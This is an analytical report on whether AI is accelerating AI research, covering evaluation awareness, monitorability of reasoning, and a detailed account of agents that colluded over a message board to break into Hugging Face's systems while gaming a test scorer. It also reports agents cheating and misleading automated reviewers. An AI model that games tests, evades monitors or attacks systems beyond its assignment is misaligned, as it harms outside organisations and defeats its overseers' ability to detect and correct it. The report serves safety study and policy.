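Estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times among Anthropic's staff using Mythos Preview. People may count time saved on work that matters little, so METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the results. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey had too few respondents and too coarse questions to reveal much about the overall risk.

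Experiments can also misjudge how much AI helps. METR has been running a trial in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. As AI tools improved, many developers became unwilling to work without them, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR (2026) thinks its results probably understate the benefit.

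Company records show larger changes. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his estimate.

Making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor. In the formula with two thirds of the weight on computing power, making staff 4 times as productive raises research effort by about 59% (4^(1/3)), and doubling research effort would require staff to be 8 times as productive. METR attributed a doubling of Anthropic's pace of development largely to AI, which suggests that either staff became far more productive or computing power is less of a bottleneck than the formula assumes.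 More chips and staff may also explain part of the increase. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded that researchers' extra productivity was probably too small to explain the jump in capability with Mythos.

Results from agents working alone are less impressive. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, mostly because many ideas fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. By METR's estimate, people would gain about 4% for $10,000. The contest is small and has few easy improvements left, so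 the result is better evidence of how original the models are than of how well they assist with ordinary research.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to estimate whether acceleration is already self-sustaining. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research, how much capability improves with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

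Algorithms become an estimated three times as efficient each year, while research effort also roughly triples. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch index. For AI to sustain this pace by speeding up AI research, without more staff or chips, those 7 points must triple research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, so acceleration would fade without more staff or chips.

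The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance because the 15% threshold depends on uncertain growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still only triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the current 9%. But effort may be growing much faster than they assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew 4.5-fold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 21%.

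The researchers call the calibration very rough and see signs that the 9% figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming. That is a fair reading of the evidence. AI is probably speeding up AI research already, and a further severalfold speed-up would not require any of the more extreme assumptions. It is still unclear whether the acceleration would then continue by itself.

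### Who holds the missing evidence

Frontier developers hold much of the evidence that could narrow these estimates.

| Evidence | What it would help to settle | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithms are really improving | Frontier developers |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How much effort each improvement takes | Frontier developers |
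| The share of technical advances that AI produces | How strongly better models feed back into research | Frontier developers, with checks by outside evaluators |
| Results from teams given different amounts of computing power at random | Whether experiments are a bottleneck | Frontier developers, or outside researchers at a smaller scale |
| Tests of whether methods found in small models work in large ones | Whether research can continue with few extra chips | Developers able to afford frontier training runs |

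Sarma and colleagues note that a company may not want to be the only one publishing such figures, since they could help rivals or attract regulators. Companies have still released more in 2026 than before, and an industry agreement on common measures could make publishing easier. The experiments would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If managers at several companies expected little from extra researchers alone, an explosion driven only by software would look less likely. If they expected nearly twice the progress, the case for preparing early would be much stronger.

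## Would tests and incidents give warning in time?

Nobody can yet say whether AI research will accelerate itself out of control, so much depends on recognising dangerous systems as they appear. Company thresholds, emergency laws and conditional slowdowns all need a reliable warning, either from an evaluation before a model harms anyone or from an incident that does limited damage. Both kinds appeared in 2026. But tests are getting harder to interpret, and OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before the company stopped the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

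### Models that recognise tests

A test of how a model tends to behave is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. A model that recognises the test may behave differently, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They usually measure it by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

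OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Apollo Research tested a near-final version for three days in six settings designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at an extra-high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Astra behaved well, falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But because of the high awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that such low rates provided no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

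More realistic tests make models less suspicious. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given Codex, its programming agent, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra really had improved, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

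Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Yet they respected the warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test, and many had misjudged its purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match tests to real cases.

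An experiment on Anthropic's models found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, gave models a task with a forbidden shortcut and then told them that the task was a test of behaviour. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. If a model cheated 34% of the time when it suspected nothing and 7% when it suspected a test, and it suspected a test in half its test runs, the measured rate of cheating would be about 20%.

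Correcting for this requires knowing how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states, so it doesn't depend only on what the model writes. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

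Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI finds that this ability grows with each generation of its models, so a new model may recognize a test that its predecessor did not. Under rapid progress, the newest models would face tests designed for much weaker ones.

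### Less evidence in written reasoning

Developers also read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour that its actions alone might not reveal. For example, a model that does badly at safety research may lack the skill or may be failing on purpose. OpenAI measured how much this helps by giving Astra a task and having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about Astra's work, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything.

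At most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read the reasoning gave less information about Astra than about Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, though it remained in some tests. Monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also control its reasoning more closely than Sol or GPT-5.5 can. OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning at will could make it misleading. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

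OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a fair defence of releasing Astra, but the decline happened in a single generation, and OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit without new evidence of good behaviour, but gave no figure for the limit. Most measurements of test awareness also rely on written reasoning, so they may increasingly miss models that recognise a test and don't mention it.

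### Tests that models outgrow

Tests of ability have the simpler weakness of running out of difficult tasks. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and cybersecurity tests have reached a similar limit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. A perfect score shows that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much, so a developer can't use it to judge how close the model is to the next threshold.

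Scores also depend on how testers count cheating. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents found a general way to work out these strings without the specified attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its string, so the shortcut could have earned a perfect score.

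OpenAI reports that there are 198 tasks no model has ever answered correctly. If the other 700 are all solvable as intended, a model that takes no shortcuts could score at most 78%. But the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which would lower that maximum to roughly 60–70%. Shortcuts behind some of the accepted answers could explain the difference. Discarding every run that involved cheating would measure the intended skill more fairly, but it could hide how dangerous the model is, because finding a shortcut may itself take considerable hacking ability.

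Careful reading can also change the count. When peralice checked some of Fable 5.2's solutions that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong at first, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own code.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be especially persistent. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

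OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for other ways to pass. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, gaining control of parts of its live systems and downloading four private collections of code.

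Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. In either case, agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to discover this on 20 July.

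Afterwards, OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training records and found that cheating, probing of computer systems and sharing of unauthorised data between agents had all increased during training, partly because successful tricks had earned rewards. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

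The outside investigators didn't check these claims, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour over a limited period. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. The volume of evidence was a larger difficulty. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

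Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. They also point to a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber tests. In some earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then went beyond their limits. So a model can do real harm because it mistakes the real world for a test.

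### The case that the warnings worked

People who expect gradual progress can reasonably see the break-in as the kind of early warning they predicted, because the agents were trying to pass a test and did limited damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to build a test of whether models facing very hard or impossible tasks would attack systems outside their assignment. In September, it reported that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Shah and colleagues' approach relies on this kind of learning from one model to the next.

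The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different simulation, which gave Astra a difficult hacking task and internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it could behave better in the real world. Still, a score of zero on a test modelled on the last incident doesn't rule out a slightly different incident.

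GPT-6.1 Astra, the later model that OpenAI shelved because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, is a clearer success for testing. The warning came before the public could use the model. But OpenAI had published Astra's perfect result on its scope test less than a month before the decision was reported. Developers evidently can't assume that good behaviour in one model will carry over to the next, even within the same family.

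Critics such as the two writers in the Breakthrough Journal blame the break-in largely on poor security. OpenAI's report gives them some support. Its staff traced an alert on 27 June to the hacking test but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they repaired it. Hacking tests resumed two days later, when the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

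If poor security was the main cause, known remedies such as stricter isolation should prevent many repeats. But this explanation also makes warnings look less useful, because OpenAI had evidence of the problem and didn't respond strongly enough.

### Generations between sign and response

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with versions 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 in between. That is four new versions in 210 days, or about one every 52 days. Version numbers are a crude measure of progress, but they give a sense of how long OpenAI took to respond. The last column assumes that models arrive ten times as fast and that people still take the same number of days to respond.

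| Sign | Days until OpenAI began containment on 20 July | Generations at the 2026 pace | Generations at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: an agent leaves the first known stray file on an internal service | 91 | 1.7 | 17 |
| About 26 May: an OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet | 55 | 1 | 10 |
| 27 June: a security alert leads staff to the hacking test | 23 | 0.4 | 4 |

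The response took about one generation from when a team noticed the behaviour, which was long enough for the problem to spread between models. The internal model that led the attack had trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. On 19 July, agents running another internal model, related to Astra, used material earlier agents had left to regain control of the same service.

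OpenAI can respond faster in future. Under its new rules, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If that rule had applied in June and the alert had counted as severe, OpenAI could have stopped the test two weeks before the attack. Even at ten times the present pace of progress, an hour's delay would be short enough to contain many problems.

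Understanding an incident takes longer. The outside investigators published their report 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, those 37 days would bring about a year's worth of progress at today's pace. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation, including the causes in training, to take weeks or months. AI can speed up that work, but people then have to trust its analysis. In a rapid acceleration, developers may therefore be able to stop a misbehaving system well before they know how to fix it.

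### Blind trials

A developer could test whether evaluators give reliable warning by planting a flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage certain code, in some of the models it gives them, without saying which ones. The results would show how many flaws the evaluators found, how often they raised false alarms and how long they took.

Such a trial needs a fair number of models. If evaluators found all 5 planted flaws, their true detection rate could be as low as 55% (0.05^(1/5), at 95% confidence). Finding 20 out of 20 would raise that lower limit to 86%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise in training, so developers should include some confirmed flaws that emerged by accident.

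Developers could also publish a forecast of each model's misbehaviour before release and compare it with what happens in use. OpenAI's simulation produced serious flags in 0.063% of Astra's tasks. If the rate in similar real work were several times higher, the simulation would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release the next model.

Companies also need to test their response. A company could run drills in which an outside team imitates the early signs of an incident without telling the staff on duty, then measures how long the staff take to stop the affected work. The time limits for both kinds of trial should match the pace of progress. At ten times the 2026 pace, a new generation would arrive about every five days, and Apollo found that three days with Astra was too short to reach a firm conclusion about its alignment.

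## Could safety research and public defences keep up?

Faster AI progress leaves less time to act on a warning, but AI can also speed up some safety and defence work. AI systems can already search code for flaws, write fixes and run small experiments on other models. They can do much less to speed up a clinical trial, the construction of a vaccine factory, a court case or a vote in parliament, because these depend on human bodies, physical equipment or people's agreement.

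### Automated safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train common faults out of a model. The ten faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score from a separate evaluator. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

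The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40% ((0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3)), although the ordinary average is 57%. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

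The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The methods also worked on a test that the agents knew nothing about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one test instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

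The people were at a disadvantage, however, because they couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. That is far too little to explain the 65-point difference on deception, but the chance to learn from each attempt might explain much of that difference. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

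In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix, so other faults could have remained or got worse undetected.

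In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues examined how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. They simulated the problem by training a strong model on a weak model's judgements. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's potential accuracy each method recovered. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80% with correct training data, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine AI agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

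The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, small enough to be due to chance. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they could change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and learn from the new score which answer was right.

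### Research without a clear score

Both studies gave the agents a number to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important safety questions have no such number. For example, a researcher may have to decide how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a much more capable one. People often judge such questions badly. If developers train agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. This can happen even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

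Combining many results can also introduce errors. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from an even chance. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance that they all rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the overall chance is about 5%, or 50 times as high. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in safety research people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

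The assisting system may also be misaligned. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things the agents did. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

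Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that much safety work can be clearly scored, and that handing it to agents frees people for questions that need judgement. Wen and colleagues also found that understanding the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing methods would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

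Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches to questions that people can't judge reliably. Developers could train agents on similar problems with known answers and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Neither approach is ready, because researchers can't confirm that the skill has carried over without some way to check the harder work, and existing methods for breaking up a judgement don't handle shared assumptions well.

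Even reliable agents may speed up the easiest research most. Five agents working in parallel can make 150 attempts in 30 rounds, which takes about 15 hours of training at 30 minutes a round. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and if each round took three days, the same search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure.

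### Adaptation buffers

Public defences have a different deadline, set by when dangerous capabilities reach criminals. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks restrictions can delay a capability's spread but not prevent it, and she wants society to use the delay to build resilience.

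Open-weight models give a rough measure of the buffer, because any user can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. At the frontier's longer-run pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close, so the four-month estimate may be too low. The essay *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, because open models do worse on private tests.

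In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on separate hacking tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But nobody was actively defending the simulated networks, and the comparison gives little indication of how soon open models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, was significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models.

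Defenders may have more time than these figures suggest if someone forecasts a capability before it exists. Toner measures the buffer from the first clear forecast, so better forecasting lengthens it. Delaying the release of open models also lengthens it.

Faster progress could shorten or lengthen the buffer. If both closed and open developers progressed three times as fast and stayed equally far apart in ability, the four-month buffer would shrink to about 40 days. If only the leading companies sped up, three months at triple speed would lengthen it from four months to ten (4 + 9 − 3), unless open developers copied the leaders' methods or trained on their models' outputs. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several dangers arrived together, or that it would work against AI systems that escape human control.

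### Software repairs and slow organisations

AI can speed up software defence considerably. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, according to a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Faster discovery also puts pressure on defenders, who sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after it becomes public.

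People still have to check much of this work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models produce in seconds plausible but false reports of flaws, which experts can spend hours or days reviewing. At three hours each, 100 reports would take one reviewer about seven and a half working weeks.

A repair also doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) focuses on organisations that rely on old software and have few security staff. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Staff may not follow such a policy, but firms without one probably take longer to install updates.

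These organisations have partly relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. If an attack takes $5,000 worth of expert time and yields $1,000, a criminal will choose another target. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to improve their security only after serious damage. Well-funded technology companies are in a better position. Murphy and Stone cite Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first, but defenders gain the advantage once they can find nearly every flaw.

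### Biology

According to the essay *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the RAND researcher Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded in 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research with the same finding and warns that AI may increase the attacker's advantage.

COVID-19 shows why faster design helps only a little. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. In December, Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by a large trial. It took until about the end of 2021 for half the world's population to receive a full initial course. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only days of those two years. AI might save more time by choosing candidates less likely to fail in trials.

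Better detection could help more. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense describes how AI could spot unusual patterns of disease across human, animal and plant health records. If cases double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner means facing an eighth as many cases.

Attackers face physical limits too, which defenders can use to their advantage. Murphy and Stone point out that a person can launch a cyberattack from a laptop but needs access to a laboratory to make a biological weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures from RAND, including limits on access to dangerous information and materials, and better detection of misuse. RAND's lead author said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Governments can introduce such measures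 and stockpile protective equipment without knowing which disease will appear.

### How long AI laws take

Even quick legislation has taken about a year from proposal to force.

| Law | Proposed | In force | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | About 51 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
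| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months |

California's figure leaves out an earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, seven months after its introduction. California took nearly two years, counting from the introduction of that bill. AI can help draft a bill or summarise objections to it, but legislators still have to agree, and companies need time to comply.

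### Comparing the buffer with response times

The table compares a four-month buffer (about 120 days) with one of about 40 days. The quarterly update is an assumption, while the vaccine timeline is based on the COVID-19 vaccination campaign and the law's lead time on California's. Each response starts on the first day of the buffer.

| Response | Time needed | 120-day buffer | 40-day buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
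| Install updates within two weeks | 14 days | 106 days to spare | 26 days to spare |
| Install updates once a quarter | 90 days | 30 days to spare | 50 days late |
| Vaccinate half the world | About 720 days | 600 days late | 680 days late |
| Pass a law and put it into force | About 360 days | 240 days late | 320 days late |

The software rows exclude the time needed to find a flaw and write the repair. If that took 30 days, the faster organisation would need 44 days and would just miss the shorter deadline. If AI cut the 30 days to 3, the faster organisation would finish with more than three weeks to spare. The slower organisation would still be 53 days late, because most of its delay comes from installation. AI therefore helps most in organisations whose own procedures are already fast.

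The comparison is too optimistic for vaccines. Work on a vaccine against an unknown pathogen can begin only once the pathogen appears, so it can't start during the buffer. In 2021, the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a large improvement, but the doses would still have to reach people. Even at today's pace, then, most biological defences and laws have to be ready before the buffer begins, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

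### Trials of defenders and automated researchers

AI companies that already give defenders early access could test how much it helps. In a trial with 60 hospitals, a company could randomly assign 20 to get a new model early, 20 to get the model early along with extra security staff, and 20 to get neither. After 40 and 120 days, testers would count how many known flaws each hospital had fixed. If the model helped only the hospitals with extra staff, a longer head start without more staff would achieve little.

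Safety researchers could run similar tests on automated research. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of a research project that finished after their training data ended, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the real results. If agents were 95% sure of each of 100 conclusions, about 5 should turn out wrong. If 20 were wrong, developers would know the agents were overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest hiding errors in a collection of research papers to see whether reviewers working with AI can find them. Good results would justify giving agents more of today's safety work. They would be weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the tests only include problems that people have already solved.

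## Could a slowdown be verified, and who would control it?

Most laws and biological defences take longer to prepare than the warning is likely to allow, so the main value of a slowdown would be extra time. But no country wants to hold back while a rival carries on in secret. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Rivals will therefore slow down together only if each can check on the other. Whoever does the checking or orders the pause also gains power they could abuse.

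### How checking changes the incentives

The table uses the scores from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first model of a race. Higher scores are better, and Country A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint beats a race for both countries, but without checks each does best by promising restraint and racing in secret.

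If inspectors catch a cheating country 90% of the time, and the honest country then races as well, cheating is worth 2.2 on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4), less than the 3 from keeping the deal. The honest country gets 1.8 on average if its rival cheats, almost as much as the 2 it would get from a race, so it risks little by signing. On these scores, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection passes 50%. Late in the Cold War, better ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

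Inspectors have to catch a cheating country before it gains its advantage. If they have a 20% chance each month of finding a secret project that needs ten months, they have an 89% chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If research becomes ten times as fast, the project needs only one month, so their chance falls to 20% and cheating is worth 3.6. The same inspectors could therefore enforce a deal under gradual progress but fail under rapid progress. This is a strong reason to start a slowdown before research speeds up.

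### What inspectors would look for

Inspectors would focus on chips because frontier training needs large numbers of specialised machines, while people can copy data and algorithms almost invisibly. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used for frontier training roughly doubled every six months over the previous decade.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, breaks verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the known data centres also do undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? A country that cheats will do so in whichever way is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the country will hide a data centre, and inspectors will have only about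 a 30% chance of catching it.

Inspectors would start with the supply of chips. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so they could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and trace older ones through sales records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* adds customs data, financial records and thermal satellite images of buildings. These methods can find a large data centre but give little idea of what its chips are doing.

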